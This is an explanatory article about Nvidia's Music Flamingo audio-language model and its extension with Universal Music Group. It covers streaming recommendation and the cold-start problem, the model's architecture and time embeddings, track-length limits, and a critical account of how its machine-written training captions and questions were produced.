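# Nvidia's Music Flamingo model and its extension with Universal Music Group

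## How people find music now, and what an audio-language model is

Music Flamingo is an audio-language model, a program that takes in a recording and a written question and answers in text. Researchers at the chipmaker Nvidia and at the University of Maryland published it in November 2025. On 6 January 2026 Universal Music Group (UMG), the world's largest record company, announced that it and Nvidia would extend the model so that listeners could find songs by more than genre and tag.

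### How streaming services choose songs

Most listeners find songs through a mixture of people and software. In a March 2026 guide for users, Spotify describes editors who put playlists together by hand and algorithms that fill much of the rest of the service. Spotify considers the algorithms' most important input to be the listener's "taste profile", which changes with every search, play, skip and save. The algorithms also use other listeners' behaviour and facts about the track, such as its genre and release date. Under Spotify's Discovery Mode, a label can mark a song as a priority to raise its chances of being played in personalised sessions, and Spotify takes a commission on the song's streams there.

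A tag is a word or two that an editor, a label or a program attaches to a track ("indie folk", "workout", "sad"), and genre is the most familiar kind. Tags are coarse, since thousands of songs can share one and differ in everything else. Search now goes somewhat beyond tags. Spotify gives the example of a user who types "low key country and rock" and may get a new playlist. A good deal of discovery also starts outside streaming apps. Luminate's *2025 Year End Music Report* (2026) credits a Netflix documentary with a sustained 16% lift in Led Zeppelin's streaming.

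The personalised part leans heavily on other people's listening. Briand, Bontempelli and colleagues (2024), in *Let's Get It Started*, report that most of the personalised systems at Deezer, the French streaming service where they work, use collaborative filtering, which means recommending what people with similar listening habits have played. Illumin, a University of Southern California magazine, has a small example. Listener A enjoys SZA's "Kill Bill" and has never played Taylor Swift's "Blank Space". Listener C enjoys both, so the service offers "Blank Space" to A. Suppose there are two more listeners, a jazz track, and a song that came out this morning:

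| Listener | "Kill Bill" | "Blank Space" | Jazz track | This morning's song |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | played | | | |
| B | played | played | | |
| C | played | played | | |
| D | played | | played | |

A user-based method compares rows. B, C and D all play "Kill Bill", as A does. Two of them also play "Blank Space" and one plays the jazz track, so "Blank Space" goes to the top of A's list. An item-based method compares columns to find songs that share listeners with "Kill Bill". It gives the same order here, because "Blank Space" shares two listeners with "Kill Bill" and the jazz track shares one. Neither method uses the sound of the songs.

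A real table has millions of rows and columns and is almost entirely blank, so services compress it. Training gives each listener and each song a vector, a short list of numbers chosen so that a listener's vector and a song's vector produce a high score when that person has played that song. The score is usually a dot product, calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. If A's vector is (0.9, 0.2) and that of "Blank Space" is (0.8, 0.1), the score is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. A jazz track at (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.09 + 0.18 = 0.27, so it ranks lower.

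### Songs that nobody has played yet

A song released this morning has an empty column, which stays empty until somebody plays the song. Neither method can recommend it because it shares no listeners with any other song, a difficulty known as the cold-start problem. The compressed version has the same problem. *Bridging the Semantic-Collaborative Gap* (2026) describes the vector of an item without interactions as either undefined or poorly estimated.

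Many songs have little or no listening data. Streaming services held 253 million tracks at the end of 2025 and added about 106,000 more each day, according to Luminate figures reported in Music Business Worldwide's *Music streaming platforms now host quarter of a BILLION tracks*. About 120.5 million of those tracks had fewer than ten streams that year. This doesn't mean they all deserve a larger audience, since many may have had a fair hearing from the few people who tried them.

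Until early 2023, the "New releases for you" section of Deezer's home page showed users new albums by their favourite artists, followed by a list that editors had picked for a whole genre. The editors' lists changed once a week and left out most new albums. Briand and colleagues then trained a small neural network to predict, on the day of an album's release, the vector that collaborative filtering would produce after a week of plays. The network used facts about the album, including its label and artist, along with any early streams and likes, and updated its predictions every four hours. In live tests between March and May 2023, the section showed three times as many new albums a week as it had with the editors' lists, and users clicked on one and a half times as many, so most of the extra albums drew no clicks. The click-through rate rose by 6%.

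The Deezer network worked from metadata and early plays, but other systems have used the sound itself for years. *Leveraging Artist Catalogs for Cold-Start Music Recommendation* (Tamm, Meehan and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach back to DeepMusic, which learned to predict a track's collaborative-filtering vector from its spectrogram, a picture of which frequencies sound at which moment. The University of Maryland's *Music-Savvy AI Built at UMD Could Help You Discover Your Next Favorite Artist* says that current services rely on clicks and behaviour "rather than musical analysis", and that they follow Taylor Swift with Sabrina Carpenter because fans of one tend to like the other. This describes collaborative filtering fairly, but the contrast is too sharp, since musical analysis was already available as a supplement.

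Audio can show which songs sound alike, but people's tastes follow sound only in part. Evidence from Tamm and colleagues suggests that audio helps recommenders less than one might hope. They trained recommenders on two large sets of listening logs and tested them on tracks that first appeared after the training period. Methods that also used the artist's identity and listeners' responses to that artist's older songs could more than double the scores of methods that used only the track's content. The scores were recall, the share of the songs a listener went on to play that the system had recommended, and NDCG, which gives more credit for songs near the top of the list. They also cite earlier work in which a very crude rule, recommending random tracks by artists the user already plays, often beat elaborate audio-based systems.

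This result has an important limit, because Tamm and colleagues tested only on artists who already appeared in the training data. They argue, reasonably, that most new tracks come from such artists. For a debut, though, a service has no older songs by the artist to draw on and must rely almost entirely on the recording and any text that comes with it. If richer analysis of the sound helps anywhere, it is likely to help with debuts.

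### What an audio-language model is

A recommender that uses audio turns a song into a vector, while an audio-language model can describe it in sentences. Ghosh, Goel and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of audio-language model in *Music Flamingo*. Encoder-only models such as CLAP place recordings and phrases in a shared vector space, so a program can find the recordings nearest to "slow piano, rain in the background", but these models don't generate text. Large audio-language models connect an audio encoder to a language model and can answer open questions. Music Flamingo is a large audio-language model, and Nvidia's *Music Flamingo* model card, the fact sheet that accompanies the download, lists its three parts.

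1. **The audio encoder** turns sound into a series of number vectors. Music Flamingo's encoder, AF-Whisper, comes from Nvidia's earlier general audio model, Audio Flamingo 3.
2. **The adaptor** converts those vectors into the form that the language model uses for words. It is a small neural network, and it is necessary because the two larger parts have different origins and their numbers mean different things.
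3. **The language model**, here Qwen2.5-7B, receives the converted sound along with the user's question and writes the answer.

The language model works in tokens, which are units of input or output. Here, each token is a piece of a word or a short slice of sound. To answer, the model computes which token is most likely to come next given everything so far, adds one, and repeats. A tempo of "125" in an answer is therefore the likely continuation of a sentence about this recording, not a reading copied from a separate tempo meter. This means a fluent answer can be wrong, and even a correct answer may not come from the audio. Ghosh and colleagues observe that leading models, when asked about famous tracks, sometimes rely on what they learned from text.

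Each audio token in Music Flamingo covers 40 milliseconds, so a second of audio takes 25 tokens and a four-minute song takes about 6,000. Nvidia and the University of Maryland raised the context length, the number of tokens a model can take in at once, from 8,192 in Audio Flamingo 3 to about 24,000, mostly to fit longer songs and longer answers.

Music Flamingo is a fine-tuned version of Audio Flamingo 3, which means the existing model was trained further on chosen data. The model card gives a small example in which a recording is paired with a question about its key and the answer "D major". The training program calculates the probability the model assigned to that answer, then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make "D major" slightly more probable for that recording.

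Much of the training material consists of captions, which are written descriptions of a piece of music, from one line to several paragraphs long. Ghosh and colleagues blame the weakness of earlier models largely on short captions, which tended to give a genre, a mood and some instruments but leave out harmony, lyrics and when things happen in the song. Their own captions average about 452 words.

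Nvidia lists Music Flamingo's output as text, with speech as an option. The model does not generate music, although Maryland's GAMMA research group, which worked on it, misleadingly calls it a system for "understanding and generation". Its link to music generation is indirect. Ghosh and colleagues point out that good captions are useful for training systems that do produce music.

### The musical terms

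On their project page Ghosh and colleagues show sample answers about well-known songs, and these are a convenient place to pick up the vocabulary.

Tempo is the speed of the beat, measured in beats per minute (BPM). The model estimates Taylor Swift's "The Fate of Ophelia" at about 125 BPM, or roughly two beats a second, and "Die With A Smile", by Lady Gaga and Bruno Mars, at 78.95 BPM. A listener tapping twice as fast to the second song would count about 158 BPM, and both counts are defensible.

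The key of a song is the group of notes it mostly uses and the one note that feels like home. Major keys tend to sound brighter than minor ones. Every major key has a relative minor, which uses the same seven notes but has a different home note. For example, the relative minor of A major is F♯ minor. Software easily confuses the two, and a model that answers "F♯ minor" for a song in A major is much closer to correct than one that answers "B♭ major".

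A chord is several notes played at once, and a chord progression is a sequence of chords. The progression the model gives for "Die With A Smile" is A, C♯ minor, F♯ minor, D major seventh. Its commentary then skips the C♯ minor chord and counts the D chord twice, a mistake anyone can spot without listening to the song.

Timbre is the quality that distinguishes a flute from a violin playing the same note at the same volume, or one singer from another. The model describes Swift's voice as clear and slightly breathy. Its description of "Die With A Smile" lists a raspy male tenor as the lead and omits Lady Gaga, who sings half of the duet. The developers chose to display these examples, so some caution about the model's descriptions of less famous songs seems wise.

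Verses and choruses are sections of a song. Verses usually repeat the same tune with new words, and choruses repeat both the tune and the words. A pre-chorus builds up to the chorus, and a bridge is a contrasting passage, usually late in the song.

### The companies and the researchers

Nvidia makes most of its money from the chips that train and run AI models, but its research groups also release their own models, including Music Flamingo. Arushi Goel of Nvidia and Sreyan Ghosh, a doctoral student at the University of Maryland, led the work jointly. Ramani Duraiswami and Dinesh Manocha are the Maryland professors on the paper. An Nvidia fellowship supported Ghosh's research, and according to the university, Ghosh planned to join the company full-time after graduating in spring 2026.

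UMG owns record labels and a music publisher, so it holds both recordings and compositions. A recording is one particular performance, while a composition is the underlying tune and words, which any number of artists may record. UMG's January announcement mentioned only "millions of tracks". According to Music Business Worldwide's *5 million songs and $288m spent on catalogs*, UMG's annual report for 2024 lists about 3.4 million recordings and a share in about 5 million compositions, up from about 4 million compositions two years before. The publisher doesn't own all of those compositions and administers many of them for others.

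UMG's 3.4 million recordings are equal to a little over 1% of the 253 million tracks on streaming services, but they earn far more than a proportionate share of the revenue. Music more than three years old brought in 66% of UMG's revenue from recordings in 2024. The hits among these older songs have years of listening data behind them, so they have no cold-start problem. For UMG, better discovery is therefore at least as much about getting people to play older recordings as about launching new ones.

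## 2024 to 2025: from Audio Flamingo to Music Flamingo, and how long a track it can hear

Music Flamingo is the fourth model in a series, and most of its design comes from the third. Nvidia released Audio Flamingo in 2024, Audio Flamingo 2 in March 2025 and Audio Flamingo 3 in July 2025. These three models covered many kinds of sound, from barking dogs to piano solos, and did not specialise in music. Each new version accepted longer recordings than the one before.

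### The first three models

Audio Flamingo adds sound to a language model that originally handled only text. Nvidia took the method, and part of the name, from Flamingo, a 2022 model that answers questions about images. The audio stays separate from the text. Extra layers between the language model's own layers let the text tokens draw on relevant parts of the audio, which is known as cross-attention, and a learned gate on each extra layer controls how much audio information gets through. *Audio Flamingo 3* (Goel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reports that this first model handled sounds and music but not speech, could hold a conversation about one clip, and accepted at most 30 seconds of audio, which is too short for a whole song.

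*Audio Flamingo 2* kept cross-attention and raised the limit to five minutes. Ghosh, Kong and colleagues (2025) cut each recording into ten-second windows and encoded them with AF-CLAP, which they had trained on more than 8 million short clips with captions. This training moves the vectors of a clip and its caption closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. To make the task harder, they added captions with the events in the wrong order, so that the encoder had to distinguish a dog barking before a train arrives from a dog barking after it.

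Each window produced 64 vectors, so five minutes of sound came to 30 × 64 = 1,920 vectors. Cross-attention reduces the computation needed to process them. It compares each text token with each audio vector, so 80 text tokens require 80 × 1,920, or about 150,000, comparisons. If the audio were in the same sequence as the text, the model would compare every item with every other, for a total of (80 + 1,920)², or 4 million.

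The design had drawbacks for music. Sixty-four vectors in ten seconds is one every 156 milliseconds, or about three per beat at 125 BPM. In the later Music Flamingo paper, Ghosh and colleagues also fault encoders like CLAP for missing spoken content and low-level features such as pitch, and a song has plenty of both. The long recordings in Audio Flamingo 2's training data were some 80,000 video soundtracks, many of them from first-person films of daily activities, rather than songs. The public couldn't try the full five minutes at first because Nvidia limited its *Audio Flamingo 2* demo to 90 seconds and promised the longer version for later.

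Nvidia dropped cross-attention in Audio Flamingo 3. Goel and colleagues instead placed the audio vectors directly in the language model's input, as tokens alongside the text, and switched to an encoder that produces 25 vectors a second. By the count used above, five minutes of sound now requires (7,500 + 80)² comparisons, about 57 million, but the model could follow speech as well as music, discuss several recordings in one conversation, and take up to ten minutes of audio. Because sound and text now share one sequence, the context length also limits how long a song can be, which causes most of the confusion over Music Flamingo's limits.

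Ghosh and colleagues write in the Music Flamingo paper that Nvidia expanded the training data substantially between the first and third versions of Audio Flamingo, but the music in it grew by only about 10%. They don't say whether this counts hours, songs or questions. The figure looks low if it counts questions, because Goel and colleagues wrote new ones for the third version about two large music collections, Music4All and the Million Song Dataset. Still, few people were better placed to know than Ghosh and colleagues, and the imbalance gives a reason for a separate music model with its own dataset, MF-Skills.

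### What Music Flamingo keeps from Audio Flamingo 3

Both models use the same encoder, adaptor and language model, and a four-minute song passes through them as follows.

The software converts the recording to mono at 16,000 samples a second. It then computes a spectrogram with one frame every 10 milliseconds, each recording the energy in 128 frequency bands, and cuts it into eight non-overlapping 30-second windows of 3,000 frames each. The encoder, AF-Whisper, halves the number of frames in each window to 1,500, and a pooling step averages neighbouring pairs to leave 750 vectors of 1,280 numbers each.

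Some information is lost before the audio reaches the encoder. A single channel doesn't preserve which sounds were on the left and which were on the right, and 16,000 samples a second can't represent frequencies above 8,000 hertz, where much of a cymbal's shimmer lies. Yet the sample answer about "Die With A Smile" on Ghosh and colleagues' project page describes guitars "panned left/right". The model cannot have got this from the sound. Descriptions in its training data do mention stereo placement, and wide guitars are a safe guess for a polished rock ballad. Any remark about stereo placement in a Music Flamingo caption is likewise a guess, even when it is correct.

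AF-Whisper began as the encoder of Whisper large-v3, a speech-recognition model. Goel and colleagues wanted one encoder for speech, sounds and music, because using a separate encoder for each led to mismatched frame rates and sometimes unstable training. They attached a text-generating network to Whisper's encoder and trained the pair to write captions covering all three. GPT-4.1 wrote the target captions from transcripts, sound descriptions and music tags. When a clip lacked one of these, Audio Flamingo 2 or Whisper supplied it, so some of what AF-Whisper learned about music came from other models' output. Later tests showed that the encoder remains weak at identifying musical keys.

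The encoder also processes each window separately. A crescendo that runs from 0:20 to 0:50 is split into two pieces, which the language model has to connect.

The adaptor comes next. Hugging Face (2026), the company whose site hosts the model, publishes code for Music Flamingo in which the adaptor has two small layers with a simple nonlinear function between them. The language model then receives 8 × 750 = 6,000 audio tokens along with the question.

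Published descriptions of the language model disagree on its number of layers. Goel and colleagues list 36 layers and 16 attention heads for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the same figures that the Audio Flamingo 2 paper lists for the 3-billion-parameter version. But the model card for a later Nvidia model with the same 7-billion-parameter base lists 28 layers. The figure of 36 was probably carried over from the earlier paper.

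### More voices and a longer context

Most songs have singers, so Nvidia and the University of Maryland began by improving how the base model handles voices. Ghosh and colleagues retrained Audio Flamingo 3 with extra data. They added transcribed speech in many languages to the first three fine-tuning stages, to cover more of the world's voices. In the third stage they also added recordings of several people talking at once, from sources such as meetings and telephone calls, because overlapping speakers pose much the same problem as a duet. The extra data also included exercises in recognising phonemes (the individual sounds of speech) and transcribing lyrics. This doesn't seem to have fully solved the problem of duets, since the sample answer left Lady Gaga out of "Die With A Smile".

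The second change was a longer context, which Ghosh and colleagues say grew from 8,192 to about 24,000 tokens. The first figure is doubtful, because they also say that Audio Flamingo 3 handled about ten minutes of audio. At 25 tokens a second, ten minutes needs 15,000 tokens, and 8,192 tokens hold only five minutes and 28 seconds. Nvidia's *Audio Flamingo 3* model card lists a limit of 16,000 tokens, enough for ten minutes of audio and about 1,000 tokens of text. The figure of 8,192 may come from the early training stages, where clips were short. If so, the context grew by about half, not threefold as the paper reports.

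### Rotary time embeddings

The third change concerns time. AF-Whisper processes each window separately, so identical passages at 0:05 and 3:05, each five seconds into its window, produce identical vectors. To answer a question such as "When does the key change?", the language model needs each vector's position in the song.

Language models usually mark order with rotary position embeddings, or RoPE. This method divides a token's vector into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates the point around the centre by an angle that depends on the token's place in the sequence. Rotary time embeddings, or RoTE, use the time in the recording instead. Arushi Goel and other Nvidia researchers introduced them in 2024 with OMCAT, a model for sound and video. Ghosh and colleagues write the two angles as

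- RoPE: θ = −i · 2π
- RoTE: θ = −τᵢ · 2π

where i is the token's index and τᵢ is its timestamp in seconds. This is shorthand. The index i is always a whole number, so the first formula on its own would turn every point through complete circles and leave it where it started. In practice each pair also has its own frequency f, and the angles become −2π · i · f and −2π · τᵢ · f.

Suppose a chord changes at 3:20, or 200 seconds into the song. At 0.04 seconds per token, the change falls on token 5,000, counting from zero. For a pair with a frequency of 0.001, RoTE rotates the point by 200 × 0.001 = 0.2 of a turn, or 72 degrees, while RoPE rotates it by 5,000 × 0.001 = 5 full turns. Under RoTE, a pair with a frequency of 1 turns once a second, so neighbouring tokens are 14.4 degrees apart, but 3:20 and 3:21 have the same angle. The slower pairs distinguish those two times, much as a clock's hour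 hand distinguishes times when the minute hand is in the same position.

With one token every 40 milliseconds, τᵢ is 0.04 × i, so for a single recording the two formulas differ only by a constant factor. One advantage of timestamps is that they don't depend on the text. If a question of 60 tokens comes before the song, the chord change moves to position 5,060 in the sequence, but its timestamp is still 200 seconds. The other advantage is that Music Flamingo applies the rotation to the encoder's output, before the adaptor, so the time becomes part of the audio vector itself. Qwen2.5-7B then adds its usual position marking.

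The released model doesn't follow the formula exactly. Hugging Face notes in the code that its version reproduces what the trained checkpoint needs and is not a direct implementation of the OMCAT method. This version rotates some pairs by the window's number and others by the position within the window, and multiplies both by the timestamp. The chord change at 3:20 is in window 6 at position 500, again counting from zero, and 6 × 750 + 500 gives 5,000 as before, so all the information about time is still there, though in a more complicated form than the paper suggests.

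On the project page, Ghosh and colleagues say that the time embeddings make it easier to locate chord changes, solos and the start of lyrics. That is plausible, but their main benchmark results compare finished models, so they don't show whether a gain comes from the embeddings, the new songs or the extra training on voices.

### Ten, fifteen or twenty minutes

Nvidia has published three different limits for the length of a track, and the token rate determines which is right. Three sources give a rate of one token per 40 milliseconds. Goel and colleagues describe an encoder that produces 50 vectors a second and a pooling step that halves that to 25. The Hugging Face code multiplies a frame of 0.01 seconds by four to get 0.04 seconds. The formula in the documentation for Transformers, Hugging Face's model library, gives 750 tokens for a 30-second window.

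| Length of track | Audio tokens | Left over from 24,000 | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 15,000 | 9,000 | Audio Flamingo 3; code for the first public Music Flamingo checkpoint |
| 15 minutes | 22,500 | 1,500 | Nvidia's project page; UMG's announcement |
| 16 minutes | 24,000 | 0 | none (the most that would fit) |
| 20 minutes | 30,000 | −6,000 | the Music Flamingo paper; the January 2026 checkpoint |

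The ten-minute limit comes from the software. The first public checkpoint (a released version of a model's trained weights) for Music Flamingo runs on the code for Audio Flamingo 3, which accepts 20 windows of 30 seconds and discards the rest. The model card by Ghosh and colleagues gives inconsistent limits, with a cap of ten minutes in the usage note but 20 minutes and 24,000 tokens in the specifications. The older code was also written for a model without time embeddings, which are one of Music Flamingo's main new features, so people who downloaded this checkpoint were apparently running it without them.

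A maximum track length of about 15 minutes best fits the stated context length. A 15-minute track leaves 1,500 tokens for the question and answer, enough for a detailed caption. An answer of 2,048 tokens, the maximum on the model card, would reduce the room for sound to about 14 minutes and 40 seconds.

Ghosh and colleagues say they extended the context to 24,000 tokens because the longest songs in their training data last 20 minutes. A 20-minute song is too long even for the extended context, and they don't explain what happened to the end of such a song.

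According to the Transformers documentation, the January 2026 checkpoint, which Nvidia labels "2601" after the year and month, accepts 40 windows of audio, or 20 minutes, and cuts off anything beyond that. Nvidia also released a companion checkpoint that writes out its reasoning before it answers, with the same cap. Both can run at this length because Qwen2.5-7B has room for about 32,000 tokens, and 20 minutes of sound takes up 30,000, which leaves space for an answer. If Nvidia kept the training length at 24,000 tokens, however, the last four minutes of a 20-minute track are past the longest input the model was trained on, and its answers about them deserve less trust.

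The maximum track length depends on the version. The first public checkpoint accepts up to ten minutes of audio, the model described in the paper has room for about 15, and the January 2026 checkpoints accept 20, possibly with weaker results towards the end.

Most pop songs fit well within every version's limit. A track of three and a half minutes takes 5,250 tokens. The limits affect symphonic movements, long live recordings and DJ mixes. A user who submits an hour-long concert to the January checkpoint will get a description based only on the first third, though it may well read as if it covered the whole concert.

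### Audio Flamingo Next

In April 2026, Nvidia and the University of Maryland released a successor, *Audio Flamingo Next* (Ghosh, Goel and colleagues, 2026). It is again a general model for speech, sounds and music, trained on about a million hours of audio, including MF-Skills. It uses the same language model, rotary time embeddings and encoder design, but the encoder was trained further. It can take up to 30 minutes of audio.

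The half-hour cap on Audio Flamingo Next Think matches the longest recordings in its training data, which Ghosh and colleagues drew from online videos lasting 5 to 30 minutes. Context length is no longer the obstacle. Nvidia's model card lists 131,072 positions, enough for 87 minutes of audio at 40 milliseconds each, and half an hour takes only 45,000. Training with such long sequences was difficult because the memory needed for attention grows with the square of the length, and the researchers had to divide single sequences among several GPUs.

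The new model comes in three versions, for general questions, detailed captions and step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning version learned to attach timestamps to its intermediate steps, so a listener can check a claim about a recording at the moment it refers to. That would be useful for music, but the roughly 43,000 training examples come from film trailers, plot recaps, mystery stories and long conversations. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the model still has difficulty when the evidence for an answer is sparse or widely separated in time. A theme that returns after 20 minutes is an example of such evidence.

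It is doubtful that Audio Flamingo Next understands music better than Music Flamingo. Ghosh and colleagues report 75.6% on MuChoMusic, a set of multiple-choice questions about music, against 74.5% for Music Flamingo. It is also slightly better at recognising solo instruments. But on a test of whether a single note comes from an acoustic, electronic or synthetic source, it scores 66.7%, below the 75.9% reported in the Music Flamingo paper. The newer paper doesn't mention that result and compares its score with the 62.0% of an older model called Pengi. On the music questions in MMAU, a broad audio test, Audio Flamingo Next's best result is 75.3%, even with GPT-5.2 answering from its captions. Music Flamingo scored above 76%. Audio Flamingo Next is the obvious choice for a long recording, but Music Flamingo may still be better for an ordinary song.

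## November 2025: how Music Flamingo was trained

Music Flamingo shares most of its architecture with Audio Flamingo 3, so its knowledge of music comes mainly from its training data. Ghosh and colleagues first improved the older model's handling of voices, then trained it in three more rounds. The first and main round used MF-Skills, a dataset of millions of song captions and question-answer pairs, together with older music datasets. A shorter second round used MF-Think, a set of written reasoning steps. The last round was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to one question and a program scores them. Other AI models wrote almost all of the new training material.

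### Short captions of short clips

Researchers in this field often start from MusicCaps, a dataset that Google released in 2023. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for MusicCaps*, it has 5,521 pieces of music, and musicians described each one with a list of short phrases ("mellow piano melody") and a caption of several sentences. Nvidia's list of training data includes 2,600 MusicCaps examples totaling 7.4 hours, so each is only about ten seconds long.

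Ghosh and colleagues argue that later datasets copied the style of MusicCaps along with its faults. The captions omit harmony, lyrics and timing, as well as a song's form and cultural background, and many describe only instrumental snippets. Question datasets were similarly limited, since most involved simple classification, such as identifying the instrument or tempo.

Ghosh and colleagues compared three audio encoders and found that the two that had learned from captions recognised genres well and keys poorly. They suspect that this is because captions mention the genre far more often than the key. The third encoder, MERT, had learned to reproduce features of the sound, and it did better on keys and worse on genres. MERT also has a different design, so captions may not be the whole explanation. The result still led Ghosh and colleagues to add exercises on chords, keys and tempo to the training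 data.

### From a recording to a 452-word caption

For MF-Skills they collected about 3 million full-length songs from many cultures and put them through four stages.

The researchers first used existing music models, which they don't name, to write short captions for 30-second segments. They deliberately kept these captions superficial because more detailed ones would be more likely to contain invented details.

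Next, they analyzed the recordings with conventional tools from music information retrieval, the field that builds software to find tempo, key, chords and similar features. A program called madmom located the beats, essentia estimated the key and Chordino listed the chords. Parakeet, a speech-recognition model from Nvidia, transcribed the lyrics.

In the third stage, a language model combined all of this into one long caption. The prompt, included in the paper's appendix, contains the short description, lyrics, tempo, key, duration and chord progression, and labels the tempo and key "ground truth". The caption was supposed to cover the genre, the instruments and production, the character of the voice, the themes of the lyrics, the structure, the mood and, where possible, some music theory. If a piece of information was missing, the model was supposed to leave it out. The prompt contains no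 recording, so the model wrote its detailed descriptions of timbre and mixing entirely from text.

Finally, a multimodal model (one that accepts more than text) filtered the captions and questions, keeping only those it rated as high quality. Ghosh and colleagues don't name this model either, or say how many it rejected.

They also rewrote captions from older collections, including the Million Song Dataset and Music4All. Their example is a pop-rock song from the 1980s:

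| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tempo | around 140 BPM | around 120 BPM |
| Key | not given | B minor |
| Instruments | guitar riffs, synthesizers | electric guitars, synthesizers, drums |
| Lyrics | not mentioned | brief connection and dreamlike memories, with a quoted line |

The new caption is more informative, but the two tempos can't both be right, since neither is double the other. Ghosh and colleagues treat the later figure as the correction, which is reasonable if the beat-tracking program is usually more reliable than the older caption. Under the prompt for adding lyrics, the model should return the original caption unchanged if the transcript is short or makes no sense, which is a sensible safeguard.

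Automatic captions are common in this field. Télécom Paris' *Internet Archive Music Dataset (IAMD)* (2026) also uses a two-stage automatic process to describe its recordings. It would be hard to get millions of long captions any other way. The drawback is that the language model behind MF-Skills can't check the tools' output against the audio, whereas a musician writing a caption for MusicCaps can listen to the clip again.

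### How labelling errors reach the model

The tempos in the published examples show how closely Music Flamingo follows its labels. The model gives 130.43 BPM for "La fille", a French pop song by Louane, and exactly the same figure for "Trava u doma", a Soviet rock song by Zemlyane. At that tempo a beat lasts 0.46 seconds. Other examples have similarly odd tempos:

| Tempo (BPM) | Length of one beat | Where it appears |
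|---|---|---|
| 65.2 | 0.92 seconds | a training caption |
| 78.95 | 0.76 seconds | Music Flamingo's caption of "Die With A Smile" |
| 93.75 | 0.64 seconds | a prompt for rewriting captions |
| 130.43 | 0.46 seconds | Music Flamingo's captions of two unrelated songs |
| 157.9 | 0.38 seconds | Music Flamingo's caption of "Jim & Pam" |

Every beat length is a whole multiple of 0.02 seconds, as it would be if a beat tracker measured time in steps of 20 milliseconds. Such a tracker could report 125, 130.43 or 136.36 BPM, but nothing in between. Ghosh and colleagues put the true tempo of "La fille" at about 128 BPM, and the nearest available value is 130.43. The 2% error hardly matters to a listener, but the decimal places in Music Flamingo's tempos would be an artefact of the labelling software, not a sign of precision. This explanation is an inference, since Ghosh and colleagues don't discuss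 the pattern, but no other source for the decimals is obvious.

Keys and chords come from separate programs, whose results can conflict. The MF-Skills caption for "Lay In Wait (part 3)", an instrumental by Benjamin Burrell, gives the key as C♯ major but lists the chords C♯ minor, F♯ minor and B minor. At least one of the programs was probably wrong. The language model had no way to check, and it made the contradiction read like a musical observation by writing that the harmony "leans heavily toward minor tonalities".

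Some mistakes probably come from the language model itself. A caption for "925", by Aimless Crusade, calls C♯ minor the relative minor of C♯ major. It is the *parallel* minor, because the two keys share a home note. The relative minor is A♯ minor, but Music Flamingo learns such mistakes as correct answers.

The clearest example of Music Flamingo learning a fault from its training captions is its comments about missing information. The training caption for "Californie", by the French rapper Bené, includes notes that the time signature is "not explicitly listed" and that the full lyrics are unavailable, despite the instruction to leave such things out. Music Flamingo's description of Michel Teló's "Ai Se Eu Te Pego" also includes a note that no time-signature information was supplied. Such a note makes no sense in an answer about a recording, so the model must have learned it from captions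 like the one for "Californie".

The version of Parakeet that Ghosh and colleagues cite covers 25 European languages, but their published captions also quote lyrics in Korean and Haitian Creole. Those lyrics may have come from existing lyric sheets or another transcription program, since the prompt allows for lyrics in several forms. The accuracy of lyrics in languages that Parakeet doesn't cover is therefore unknown. For Audio Flamingo Next, Ghosh and colleagues added more lyric data, especially for songs not in English.

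The paper includes only five complete MF-Skills captions without reasoning, too few to estimate how common any of these faults are. But the authors presumably chose good examples, and they had all passed the filter.

### Questions about the songs

Ghosh and colleagues decided what questions to write by looking at where Audio Flamingo 3 did badly on existing tests. They settled on five skills: following events in time, identifying attributes such as instruments, analysing harmony, connecting answers to the voice and lyrics, and comparing parts of a song. They also wanted questions on tasks that Western datasets neglect, such as identifying a raga (a melodic framework in Indian classical music) or overlapping rhythms in African drumming. They later evaluated the finished model on most of the same tests, which is common practice but means that the subjects of those tests had shaped the training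 data.

The model that wrote the questions, unlike the one that wrote the captions, received the recordings along with the metadata. It was prompted to write 12 to 20 questions per song, each with an answer, a short justification and, where relevant, timestamps. Typical questions are when the singer enters, which chord comes just before another, and how many drum fills occur after the first minute. At 12 to 20 per song, 1.8 million questions would need only 90,000 to 150,000 songs. Unless the filter removed most of the questions, the great majority of the 3 million songs have a caption but no questions.

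The prompt contains contradictory instructions for cases where the audio and metadata disagree. The model is supposed to check chords and keys against the audio and write "according to metadata" if they conflict, but a later instruction forbids that phrase because Music Flamingo will receive only the song. This seems to have led to some awkward questions. A later prompt, for MF-Think, includes an instruction to repair questions that mention metadata, such as one about why a track's tempo is described differently in two places.

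Another suggested question is which instrument is on the far left or right of the stereo image. Music Flamingo receives only mono sound, so any such questions that passed the filter would have trained it to guess.

Multiple-choice questions have a further weakness, since a model may find the right option without using the recording. Ghosh and colleagues give an example from an older dataset that asks for the genre of a track and offers jazz, classical, rock and spoken word. "Spoken word" stands out because the other three are kinds of music. They had a language model add six more options:

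- audiobook narration
- a cappella rap with no beat
- the introduction to a podcast
- a documentary voice-over
- a theatrical monologue
- spoken-word poetry

With ten options, random guessing succeeds 10% of the time, down from 25%. A guesser who notices that seven of the options involve a voice without ordinary musical backing could rule out the other three and have about a 14% chance. The extra options probably make most questions harder, but here they have also created a new problem. "Spoken word" and "spoken-word poetry" could both be correct for the same track, and a program that checks for an exact match would mark one of them wrong.

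### Conflicting figures for the data

The size of MF-Skills depends on where one looks.

| Source | Songs | Captions | Questions | Total examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper, introduction | not given | not given | not given | over 4 million |
| Paper, description of the dataset | about 3 million | about 3.4 million | about 1.8 million | about 5.2 million |
| Paper, list of training data | not given | not given | not given | 3 million |
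| Project page | about 2 million | 2.1 million | about 0.9 million | about 3 million |
| University's article | over 4 million | one per song | 1.8 million | not given |

The project page and the paper's training data table both list 3 million examples. This is probably the best estimate of what the model trained on, because the table also shows how often the training program used each dataset. The figure of 5.2 million may describe a larger version of MF-Skills from before or after that training run. The University of Maryland's "over 4 million songs" looks like a misreading of the "4M+" examples in the paper's introduction.

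Nvidia's other documents don't show which figure in the table is correct. The model card by Ghosh and colleagues lists between 10,000 and 1 million hours of training audio. At four minutes a song, 2 million songs last about 133,000 hours and 4 million last about 267,000, so every figure in the table falls within that range.

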